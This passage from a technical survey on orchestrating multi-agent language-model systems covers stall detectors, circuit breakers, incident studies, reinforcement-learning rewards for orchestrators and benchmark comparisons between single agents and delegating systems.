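Later systems keep the ledger but rely less on the orchestrator's own account. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that stores each task with an ID, a description, an owner and a status. Automated tools check that the record is complete and coherent, for example that every pending task has an owner. These checks make vague claims of progress easier to spot, but they don't establish that a task marked as finished contains a correct proof.

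Khurana's monitor checks the data instead, using fixed rules and no model calls. It issues a warning if a step removes at least 30% of a table's rows and treats a loss of 90% as critical. It can then make the system continue, pause, retry or abort. These checks can catch a faulty filter that produces a valid table with most of the data missing. But a step that correctly turns 5,000 sales into 12 monthly totals also removes more than 99% of the rows, so the rules need to allow for what each step is supposed to do.

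Khurana's system also has two levels of recovery. After one failed step, it reworks the current phase of the plan. If that fails repeatedly, it goes back to planning with a log of the failures, so the new plan can avoid the same approach. The system caps retries for each phase and for the whole run.

A person can also review the orchestrator's plans. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), Magentic-One's successor, the orchestrator needs the user's approval for a new plan. Microsoft now offers a version of the design in its Agent Framework, where developers can require someone to approve each plan or ask for changes. Review is off by default in Python but on in .NET. After a stall, the reviewer can see the proposed plan and the latest progress ledger.

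A reviewer might notice that two requirements conflict, or might supply a fact that no subagent can find. But the run has to wait for the reviewer, who may approve the plan without reading it. In Microsoft's sample code, the reviewer can approve a plan just by pressing Enter.

The framework has separate caps on rounds, consecutive stalls and plan resets. Microsoft's sample sets them to 10, 3 and 2, but doesn't present these values as defaults. It takes four consecutive stalled rounds to exceed the stall cap, so the original plan and two replacements could use 12 stalled rounds in total. If the round count carries over between plans, the run would reach its 10-round cap before the third plan had used all four of its stalled rounds.

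### Agent Mesh: 147 incidents on one platform

The most detailed account of these mechanisms failing in practice is *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026). It describes a platform that uses agents to write, test and repair software, often with several components per project. The paper studies 147 incidents that the team recorded as it diagnosed them, across 81 identified runs.

In one incident, an agent responsible for independent checks made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so the platform's several error alarms did not go off, and the agent's step budget was large enough to let it continue. A person eventually stopped the run.

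Many online services use a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests when too many fail. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that agents need breakers based on progress instead, because the usual failure is a series of successful actions that no longer changes the outcome. Their platform now has breakers at five levels:

- **Tool call:** stops after four identical calls.
- **Session:** stops after four turns in which the agent neither finds new information nor changes anything.
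- **Failure:** limits how often the same failure can recur.
- **Component:** limits repairs to one part of the software, but gives it a round with a stronger model before stopping.
- **Run:** limits the whole run.

The first breaker would have stopped the 54-call loop in less than a minute at the loop's average speed. The session breaker compares file contents, so rereading a file counts as new information if the file has changed. The team added this distinction after an earlier version treated agents as stuck when they were checking their own edits.

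### A detector that could only report failure

One of the platform's stall detectors itself caused failures. It compared the evidence from successive repair attempts and declared a stall if the evidence stayed the same. For one class of failures, the evidence was only the name of the failing check. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so every such repair by a model counted as stalled in its third round.

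This toy example shows the problem. An orchestrator sends a subagent to repair a program with four failing tests, A to D, and the surrounding program runs the tests after each attempt. A stall detector stops the run when its fingerprint $f_t$ is the same three times in a row:

$$f_t = f_{t-1} = f_{t-2}.$$

| Round | Tests still failing in a stuck run | Tests still failing in a working repair | Name of the failing check in both runs |
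|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | "unit tests" |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | B, D | "unit tests" |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | D | "unit tests" |
| 4 | – | None | – |

If the fingerprint is the name of the check, the detector correctly stops the stuck run in round 3, but it also stops the working repair in that round, one round before the repair would have succeeded. A developer who tested the detector only on stuck runs would think it was reliable, since it catches all of them.

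If the fingerprint is the list of failing tests, the detector still stops the stuck run but lets the repair finish. However, it misses a repair that alternates between breaking A and breaking B, because the same list never appears three times in a row. To catch that, the program would also need to compare each list with all the earlier ones. The list also doesn't show progress within a test, such as when test D gets much further before failing.

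On the real platform, the constant name also disabled a second safeguard, meant to give repairs more budget when they were making progress. One run had all six components working at one point but ended with only three. Before the detector stopped the run's leading component, that component had gone from crashing to failing five tests, then two. Both remaining tests needed only one missing dictionary key to pass.

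Shaikh and colleagues' fix discards any identifier that a repair strategy always reports, and both safeguards now use the same measure. They tested the fix on replays of a working repair and a stuck one. The working repair continued, and the stuck one still stopped. When they removed the filter, the detector again stopped the working repair in round 3. When they instead removed the backup evidence that the detector uses once the constant identifiers are gone, the stuck repair never stopped.

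### Checks that blocked correct work

The stall detector was one of twelve cases in which the platform's own checks blocked correct work. Six of them show how varied the causes were:

| What the platform blocked | Cost | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or editing files outside a suspected set | 107 agent turns, no accepted edits, component lost | The defect was in a file outside the set |
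| Repairs that were making progress | Fell from six working components to three | The detector compared a constant name |
| A standard way of writing code in one framework | 16 rejected edits across four services | The framework's own documentation recommended it |
| An application that had passed every earlier check | Six repair loops in about an hour | The new check left out the login information the application needed |
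| A component without certain test data | Recovery budget used up | The check required 11 items, but only three were real requirements |
| A component with an unexpected empty file | The same evidence until the component failed | A test program had created the file |

Incorrect checks can also cause reject-and-rewrite loops. If no correct edit can satisfy the check, better briefs and more rounds won't help. All twelve cases ended with a failed component or an exhausted recovery budget, although the team later confirmed that the work was correct.

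Accepting the wrong thing can also do harm. In one case, an agent correctly diagnosed a fault and appealed through the platform. The platform accepted the appeal but applied it to the wrong file, which left no way to repair the component.

Other incidents had causes outside the stall detectors. A component kept failing a test that expected one event in a log, because the log still contained events from earlier attempts. In another case, the platform flagged five components for a fault in two of them, and agents tried to repair the other three until they broke working code. When briefs named only files that the agents couldn't change, one repair period took 943 tool turns over 71 minutes. The agents used almost half of those turns to read and search.

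The team now tests thirteen of its checks at startup on examples of correct work, and the platform won't start if any check rejects a correct example. If an agent tries twice to open a blocked file that belongs to its component, the platform gives it access. This happened five times in one run, including for a file that had been blocked the day before, causing a component to fail. The team also deliberately introduces the fault each check is supposed to catch, and deletes the check if it misses the fault.

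One later run shows why a stall signal shouldn't always end the work. It lasted almost five hours and produced 23 stall verdicts, but the platform didn't stop any component that was still improving. The run passed all 21 required checks.

Shaikh and colleagues say they can't measure how much their changes helped. They studied one system, which they had built and diagnosed themselves, without a controlled comparison. Other parts of the platform were changing at the same time, so better results after a fix may have other causes. Their evidence about what went wrong is stronger, because in most cases they could undo a fix and reproduce the failure.

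The incidents also don't provide failure rates, because the team was more likely to record interesting problems than routine ones and its platform has unusually many checks. A system with fewer checks would have fewer chances to block correct work but would let more bad work through.

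## Training the orchestrator to delegate

People write the meta-prompts, example calls and limits that control most orchestrators. They can instead reward an orchestrator for finished tasks and let it learn which models to call and what to put in the briefs. Su and colleagues trained a small orchestrator after finding biases in prompted ones.

Orchestrators usually learn to delegate through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The model doesn't need a demonstration of good delegation, but it can learn only from what it happens to try.

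A reward for correct final answers does little to discourage stalls directly. A run that repeats itself ten times before succeeding gets the same reward as one that succeeds in three rounds. Stalling lowers the reward only if the run hits a limit or ends with a wrong answer, so the effect of training depends heavily on those limits.

### The Conductor's plans

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, an orchestrator from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Conductor started as Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the models it directs.

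The Conductor writes its whole plan in one output. For each step, the plan gives a model, a brief and the earlier messages that the model may see. This is its plan for a programming problem about counting certain sections of a list:

| Step | Model | Brief (shortened) | Earlier messages |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Implement the algorithm in Python | All |

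The program runs the steps in order and returns the last reply as the answer. A plan can have up to five steps.

Unlike Suzgun and Kalai's orchestrator, the Conductor writes every brief before any subagent has replied, so it can't copy one subagent's answer into the next brief. Instead, the program passes earlier messages along, which avoids the copying errors that Li and colleagues found. In the main version, a subagent receives either all the earlier messages or none.

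### The reward

The reward for a plan is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program can't read the plan} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the plan runs but the answer is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the answer is correct.} \end{cases}$$

For each question, the Conductor writes 64 plans, and training compares them with one another. Plan $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 64 rewards. Suppose 16 plans lead to the correct answer and the other 48 run but fail. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each successful plan scores about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training then makes the successful plans more likely and the others less likely. If all 64 plans get the same reward, there is nothing to learn from that question.

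The training set had 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and general reasoning. Each of the 200 training iterations used four questions, and the Conductor wrote 64 plans per question, for a total of $200 \times 4 \times 64 = 51{,}200$ plans. Training ran on only two high-end graphics processors, although the subagents' work needed many more model calls.

The pool contained GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B appeared twice, with and without extended reasoning, so the pool offered seven choices.

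The Conductor's plans averaged three steps, well below the maximum, even though the reward doesn't depend on plan length. It typically used one or two steps for multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming problems. On many programming problems, it had Gemini and Claude plan a solution and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked much better than using GPT-5 as the planner.

### Example workflows and numbered models

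A small model might never find a good plan without examples to start from, so Nielsen and colleagues put four example workflows in the Conductor's prompt. The workflows show the required format, like the example calls in MetaSynth, but they also affect which plans the Conductor tries during training.

The examples come from earlier training runs, and the researchers chose them to vary the number of steps and the models used. In one, two models answer the same medical question independently and a third checks their answers. In another, four models are used to evaluate a mathematical limit. If every example had two steps and ended with the same model, the Conductor might rarely generate any other arrangement.

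The examples worked best when they came from different kinds of problems than those in the training set. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the Conductor could simply copy a strategy from examples of familiar problems, whereas examples of unfamiliar ones gave it useful information about the models without a strategy to copy.

The prompt also lists the models only as "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on. Prompted orchestrators often favour familiar names, and without names the Conductor has to learn by trial which models are good at what. But the numbers are meaningful only for the pool used in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained a further version on random subsets of the pool, and it performed well when only the open-weight models were available. Those subsets came from the same seven models, so this doesn't show that it could use a new one.

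### Scores against models and other orchestrators

With generous limits on reasoning, the Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. This table shows four of the benchmarks, along with results for GPT-5 and Gemini as untrained orchestrators:

| System | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
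|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 46.5 | 74.3 | 37.2 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 67.2 | 78.3 | 37.5 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 alone | 82.9 | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 directing all seven | 50.9 | 76.7 | 34.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 directing the best three | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini directing the best three | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 |
| Conductor | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |

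LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench test programming, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The Conductor beat the best single model on all four, but some margins were small. AIME has 30 questions, so the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 there was less than one question on average.

The comparison with Gemini as the orchestrator is more informative about the effect of training. The Conductor led by 13.6 points on LiveCodeBench, but by an average of only 0.9 points on the other three benchmarks. Of the four, only LiveCodeBench had problems in the training set, although the test used a newer version. Most of the benefit of training over prompting a strong model therefore appeared on a kind of task the Conductor had trained on.

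Nielsen and colleagues say the untrained orchestrators relied on mistaken beliefs about which models were good at what. This would make sense if the orchestrators could see the models' names, but the paper also says they used the same prompting setup as the Conductor, and that setup hides the names. If they saw only numbers, part of the Conductor's advantage would come from having learned which model each number referred to.

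A second set of tests tightly limited every model's output and reasoning. Across the four kinds of problem used in training, the Conductor averaged 72.4%. The best single model, Gemini, scored 64.1%, and GPT-5 scored 64.5% when it could revise its answer repeatedly. Mixture-of-Agents, in which all seven models answer and one combines the answers, scored 62.1%. MASRouter, a trained system that chooses among roles and structures that people designed, scored 56.9%.

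The Conductor cost about 2.4 cents per question, half as much as Mixture-of-Agents. The paper says only one other orchestration method was cheaper, but by its own figures MASRouter cost 1.3 cents. MASRouter used more tokens than the Conductor, but presumably from cheaper models.

### What the Conductor's parts contribute

To see which parts mattered, Nielsen and colleagues trained several other versions. These are their scores under the tight limits:

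| Version | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main version | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 |
| Every brief is "Solve the user question" | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| No example workflows | 82.0 | 92.7 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Examples from the same kinds of problem | 88.2 | 92.3 | 42.6 | 58.3 |
| Finer control over earlier messages | 88.7 | 93.6 | 42.3 | 61.2 |

Removing the examples lowered scores the most, by 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench and 7.3 on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Custom briefs added 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench but less than one point on each of the other benchmarks. Nielsen and colleagues think this is because programming problems contain many constraints and formatting requirements, while most of the other questions are only a few sentences long.

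The finer control let the Conductor show a subagent the replies from, say, steps 1 and 3 but not step 2. The Conductor learned to use this option but got no clear benefit.

In a separate test, GPT-5 replaced every subagent. Across AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, this version averaged 69.8%, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 alone and 72.9% for the full Conductor. On these benchmarks, having different models to choose from seems to have helped more than dividing the work among copies of one model.

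A larger orchestrator may have an advantage in writing briefs. The 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to pick the same models as the 7-billion-parameter version but scored lower. In one of the smaller version's plans, the first brief asked for a final value "without explanations", so the next model had no reasoning to check. The user had asked for an answer in that form, but the Conductor passed the request on at the wrong step.

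### A plan that can't loop

A five-step plan can waste steps, for example by asking three models in a row to check a correct answer, but it ends after the fifth, whereas an open-ended conversation can keep adding checks. Because the format rules out long loops with or without training, the Conductor's low step count isn't evidence that training eliminated repetitive loops. Nielsen and colleagues measure accuracy, cost and plan length, but don't report how often steps repeated earlier work.

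The Conductor sometimes asked Gemini to come up with the subtasks and direct the other models, which the researchers call "task abdication". In a system where subagents can create subagents, this could start a long chain of agents passing the job down. The fixed length also limited this risk here, because the later steps were already in the plan.

However, the Conductor can't revise the steps partway through. If step 2 shows that the approach in step 1 was wrong, steps 3 to 5 still run as written.

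A recursive version partly fixes this. After a plan finishes, the program shows the Conductor its plan and the final reply. The Conductor can accept the reply by returning three empty lists, or it can write another plan. This brings back the possibility of a loop, so the program caps the number of extra plans. With a cap of $R$, there can be at most

$$5(R+1)$$

subagent calls if each plan has up to five steps.

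The researchers trained this version for another 20 iterations, forcing a second plan in half the attempts. Under the tight limits, its score rose from 37.8% to 40.0% on BigCodeBench and from 81.3% to 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, or about three more programming problems and two more science questions answered correctly. Its AIME score stayed at 66.7%. On BigCodeBench, the second plans used GPT-5 less and Claude and Gemini more, which suggests that the Conductor responded to poor first answers.

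But the orchestrator also requested checks that may have been unnecessary. In one published example, it described the first answer as apparently correct, then requested two more rounds of verification "to ensure robustness". Without the cap, it could give the same reason after every plan.

### Revising a subagent's task while it works

Even the recursive Conductor has to wait for a plan to finish. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let a subagent pause mid-task and ask the orchestrator for help. Its message describes the current state of the work, the change it is requesting and the evidence for that change. The orchestrator can then stop the subagent, or it can revise the task, supply more information, add tools or extend the budget. A subagent that continues keeps its history, so it doesn't have to repeat what it has already done.

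A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a subagent works for $H$ steps, a problem is equally likely to appear at any point, and the orchestrator can respond only at the end. The probability that help arrives within $\delta$ steps of the problem is

$$\frac{\delta}{H} \quad \text{for } \delta \leq H.$$

Most of the experiments use a default budget of 30 steps. With that budget, help would arrive within five steps only 17% of the time, and the average wait would be 15 steps.

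However, the subagent still has to recognise that it's stuck. In one run, the task was to find Greenland's 2020 population as listed on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. The subagent's searches kept returning figures for other years, but it didn't ask for access to older versions of the page until entry 27. The published record omits 22 consecutive entries of repeated search attempts. The orchestrator then gave the subagent a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The subagent's next action found the figure, 56,081.

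The request ended the stall, but much later than it could have. A similarity detector might have prompted it sooner.

Feng and colleagues also tested recovery directly by randomly removing tools while subagents were working. With requests for help, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. These figures come closer to measuring stalls than a final score does, but a missing tool is easier to notice than a fruitless search. The orchestrator was Gemini 3 Flash without special training, so the result is evidence for the ability to revise tasks, not for an effect of training.

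### Learning from requests for help

These requests from subagents can also be useful in training because they often show which brief was at fault, which a single reward at the end of a long run doesn't.

In one training example, the orchestrator had to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. It already had the figures for 18 postal codes and asked a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but left the 18 figures out of the brief. The subagent found a minimum of 12.17 among its 12 and then asked for the missing data, which included a postal code with a rate of 3.44. The run still succeeded, so a reward based only on the final result would have reinforced the faulty brief along with the rest of the run.

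Feng and colleagues' training method is designed to correct such a brief:

1. A small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B, first learns to imitate decisions by Gemini 3 Flash.
2. It then directs subagents on training tasks. When a subagent sends feedback, a copy of the original 9B model judges whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator caused the problem. If so, it writes a hint, such as to include the figures already collected.
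3. A frozen copy of the orchestrator, called the teacher, gets the original situation plus the hint. The orchestrator gets the situation without the hint and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
4. The orchestrator also trains on its decisions from successful runs.

If $s$ is the situation and $h$ is the hint, the third step reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^{+}(\cdot \mid s, h)\bigr),$$

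which measures how far the orchestrator's probabilities $\pi$ are from the teacher's probabilities $\pi^{+}$. The aim is for the orchestrator to write a better brief the first time, without needing the hint.

The researchers tested it on GAIA and on GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated apps where messages and other events arrive while an agent is working:

| Training of the 9B orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
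|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitation | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation and successful runs | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation and hints | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| All three | 77.9% | 49.2% |

On GAIA2, most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Adding hints to the other two kinds of training raised the score by 1.8 points on GAIA (about three tasks) and 3.1 points on GAIA2 (about four tasks). The small 9B model also seems to have needed training to benefit from revisions on GAIA2. Without training, it scored 29.7% both in this system and in *AOrchestra*, where the orchestrator has to wait for each subagent to finish.

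These final success rates don't show whether the trained orchestrator's subagents got stuck less often. A revision can even mislead a subagent. In another training run, the orchestrator guessed that an article was on academic-writing.org. The subagent searched that site and found a company selling essays, and the run eventually timed out. The resulting hint was to avoid suggesting unverified websites.

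### Moonshot's agent swarm

The Conductor runs subagents one at a time, as does Feng and colleagues' system. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash and Flux, to run many at once. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" in which the orchestrator creates subagents as needed and chooses their roles. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents.

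During training, only the orchestrator changes. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. If both changed together, it would be hard to tell whether a run failed because of a bad brief or bad work by a subagent. Freezing the subagents also avoids the "lazy agent" problem described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), where an agent that contributes almost nothing gets as much credit as the others because all agents share a reward.

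Moonshot encountered two opposite failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself, one step at a time. In "spurious parallelism", it creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully, because training rewards it for creating them.

Serial collapse can happen even if delegation would eventually be better. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds 40% of the time alone, 20% of the time with clumsy delegation and 60% with skilful delegation. At first its delegation is clumsy, so a reward for success alone pushes it towards working alone, and it may never get enough practice to reach 60%. A bonus of 0.3 for delegating would raise the average reward for clumsy delegation to 0.5, above the 0.4 for working alone. (These numbers are invented.)

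But a bonus for creating subagents also makes pointless ones profitable. Moonshot therefore used three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, the second for the share of subtasks they complete, and the third for the quality of the final result. The weights on the first two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the final result.

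The completion term should discourage subtasks that subagents can't finish, but it could still reward trivial ones. The timing of the reductions matters too. In the invented example, if the bonus disappears before delegation succeeds more than 40% of the time, the orchestrator has an incentive to go back to working alone. According to the survey, Moonshot hasn't disclosed its schedule for the reductions.

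### Counting only the slowest subagent

Moonshot also limited runs by "critical steps" instead of total steps. For a run with $T$ stages, the number of critical steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr),$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

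Suppose a task needs 100 steps of reading. If four subagents do 25 steps each in parallel, and the orchestrator uses one step to brief them and one to write the answer, the run takes 27 critical steps. If one subagent does 70 steps and the others do 10 each, the run takes 72. A limit of 50 critical steps would allow the first plan but rule out the second, as well as a single agent working alone. Many of Moonshot's training tasks were similarly hard to finish one step at a time, but the prompts never included instructions to work in parallel.

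An orchestrator that is too slow fails under such a limit, so the limit might also discourage it from repeating the same call round after round. It does much less to prevent waste within a round. Adding 50 subagents that each take one pointless step would leave the first plan at 27 critical steps, so the metric would neither reward nor penalise them.

Moonshot reports that accuracy and the number of subagents running in parallel both rose during training. The trained swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. A single agent that cleared its old history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so managing context may account for much of the gain. On WideSearch, which tests gathering information from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

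These comparisons show what a trained orchestrator gains from having subagents, but they don't separate the effects of the reward terms. The main text of *Kimi K2.5* has no test that removes one term at a time, and it doesn't report how often serial collapse or spurious parallelism occurred with and without those terms. The BrowseComp runs were also limited to 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each subagent.

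*SwarmBench*, a later comparison, suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to use many subagents, but not always efficiently. Kimi K2.5 ran more of them at once than any other model tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Moonshot has since raised the maximum to 300 subagents in Kimi K2.6, whose orchestrator can reassign work when a subagent fails or stalls. The company hasn't disclosed how it trained that model, so it isn't clear whether this ability comes from training or from the surrounding software.

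## When delegation beats a single model and when it does not

Anyone who can set up an orchestrator can usually also give the whole task to one model. The orchestrated systems that clearly outperformed single models in early results often had advantages besides delegation, such as access to code or a much larger budget.

### The 2024 scores

Suzgun and Kalai compared meta-prompting with five other ways of prompting GPT-4 on eight tasks. Standard prompting only asks the question, and step-by-step prompting adds "Let's think step by step". Multi-persona prompting makes one call write a whole discussion among several characters. The other two were versions of expert prompting, which averaged 56.9% and 54.6%. These are the remaining scores, in percent:

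| Task | Standard | Step-by-step | Multi-persona | Meta-prompting | Meta-prompting with Python |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkmate-in-One | 36.4 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 56.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Multilingual maths | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
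| Python puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
| Sonnet writing | 62.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Word sorting | 80.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
| Average | 54.8 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

With Python, meta-prompting beat standard prompting by 18.1 points. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 17.1, apparently by mistake.) But Python accounts for 11.5 of the 18.1 points, and none of the other methods could run code. Without Python, meta-prompting led step-by-step prompting by only 2.3 points, and that lead came entirely from the chess problems. On the other seven tasks, step-by-step prompting averaged 62.9% and meta-prompting 62.0%.

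The missing comparison matters for the Game of 24, for example, because a single GPT-4 call with a Python interpreter would probably have solved many of these puzzles too. There are 24 ways to order four numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and five ways to place the brackets, so a short program can try all $24 \times 64 \times 5 = 7{,}680$ expressions almost instantly.

Checkmate-in-One is the best evidence for delegation itself. Meta-prompting solved 52 more of the 250 problems than standard prompting, and adding Python made no difference. However, meta-prompting used about six model calls per problem, while standard prompting used one. Suzgun and Kalai didn't test whether asking GPT-4 six times and taking the most common answer would have worked as well.

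The evidence for "fresh eyes" is also mixed. Without Python, separate contexts did far better on chess than a multi-persona discussion, but worse on the Game of 24 and arithmetic. On multilingual maths, meta-prompting barely changed the average score, although scores rose by 4 to 6 points in Bengali and Telugu, which had the lowest starting scores.

The orchestrator reported failure more often than standard prompting did on both chess and the Game of 24, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. On chess, it reported failure 10 times with Python and 12 times without. On the 100 Game of 24 puzzles, meta-prompting with Python gave 24 wrong answers, compared with 95 for standard prompting, though most of that difference came from its extra correct answers.

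With the weaker GPT-3.5, meta-prompting helped on sonnets and chess but didn't consistently beat simpler prompts elsewhere. Suzgun and Kalai suspected that GPT-3.5 was worse at playing roles and handling long histories, and suggested that larger models might benefit more.

### Smaller gains from stronger models

Better models also need less help. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, took published results for three multi-agent systems that used early ChatGPT models and repeated the comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair of scores is for a single agent and then for several:

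| System and test | ChatGPT | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Share of single-agent errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 93.2 | 63% → 31% |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (programming) | 52.2 → 68.2 | 79.6 → 80.8 | 33% → 6% |
| Debate on GSM8K (school maths) | 77 → 85 | 93.8 → 94.6 | 35% → 13% |

The gains had to shrink somewhat as scores approached 100%, but the share of the single agent's errors that the extra agents removed, shown in the last column, also fell. Different teams produced the old and new figures, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The systems also used fixed roles or debates, without an orchestrator that wrote its own briefs.

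Across their wider set of tests, Gao, Li and colleagues found that a single agent and a multi-agent system either both succeeded or both failed in about 80% of cases. They explain this by saying that the hardest subtask often decides the result. Dividing up the other subtasks doesn't help if a single model can't do the hardest one, and is probably unnecessary if it can.

They also describe two ways extra agents made things worse. Sometimes an agent received too much advice, as when a reviewer listed so many unnecessary edge cases that the coder's program failed. In other runs, useful information was lost. One maths agent found the correct answer, 55, but a summary reported only that the agents disagreed. In the next round, the same agent reasoned its way to the wrong answer, 28.

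AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was an exception, and the multi-agent system consistently did better there. But it used about 38,800 input tokens and 21,200 output tokens per problem, while the single agent used 176 and 1,900. Across all the datasets, multi-agent systems used between 1.2 and 220 times as many input tokens as single agents, so it's hard to tell whether the extra agents helped or just the extra computation.

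### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. They gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, so the multi-agent systems had to divide those tokens among their agents.

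In the sequential system, a planner splits the question into steps, workers answer them in order and another call combines the results. The parallel system does the same with roughly independent subtasks. In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Thinking-token limit | Single model | Sequential | Parallel | Debate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
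| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single model was the best or statistically tied with the best. Its lead over debate nearly disappeared at 10,000 tokens, but debate didn't overtake it on average.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to a single model, and $M$ the messages that agents write from that context. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

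$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting the context as messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A perfect reader of the context would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages.

This argument has two limits. Models aren't perfect readers, so a good summary may be more useful to them than the full text. And the inequality applies only if the messages come from $C$ alone, but a subagent that searches the web or runs a test can bring in information the orchestrator never had. The experiments didn't include tools, so they don't cover much of what subagents do in current products.

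Choosing between the two approaches for each question could raise accuracy. On 1,175 of the harder questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token limit, the single model and the sequential system were both right on 265 and both wrong on 714. Only the single model was right on 124, and only the sequential system on 72. A perfect chooser would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for always using the single model, but it would need to know in advance which questions to delegate.

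In one *SwarmBench* experiment, however, orchestration beat a single agent on several kinds of task at equal spending. Claude Haiku 4.5 either orchestrated subagents or worked alone, and when alone it could keep revising until it had spent as much as the orchestrated system did on average. On writing long survey articles, the extra revision raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the orchestrated system scored 40.5. Orchestration also did better at reading many documents and gathering facts from the web, but not at diagnosing software failures.

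Extra spending therefore explains only about a third of the gap on survey articles. The orchestrator could also call models from other companies, so some of the rest may come from having a choice of models. Nielsen and colleagues' tests of the Conductor suggested the same. The tasks also differed greatly from short questions with one answer. The document-reading problems averaged over 200,000 tokens each, which gives subagents a much better opportunity to help.

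### A whole procedure in one prompt

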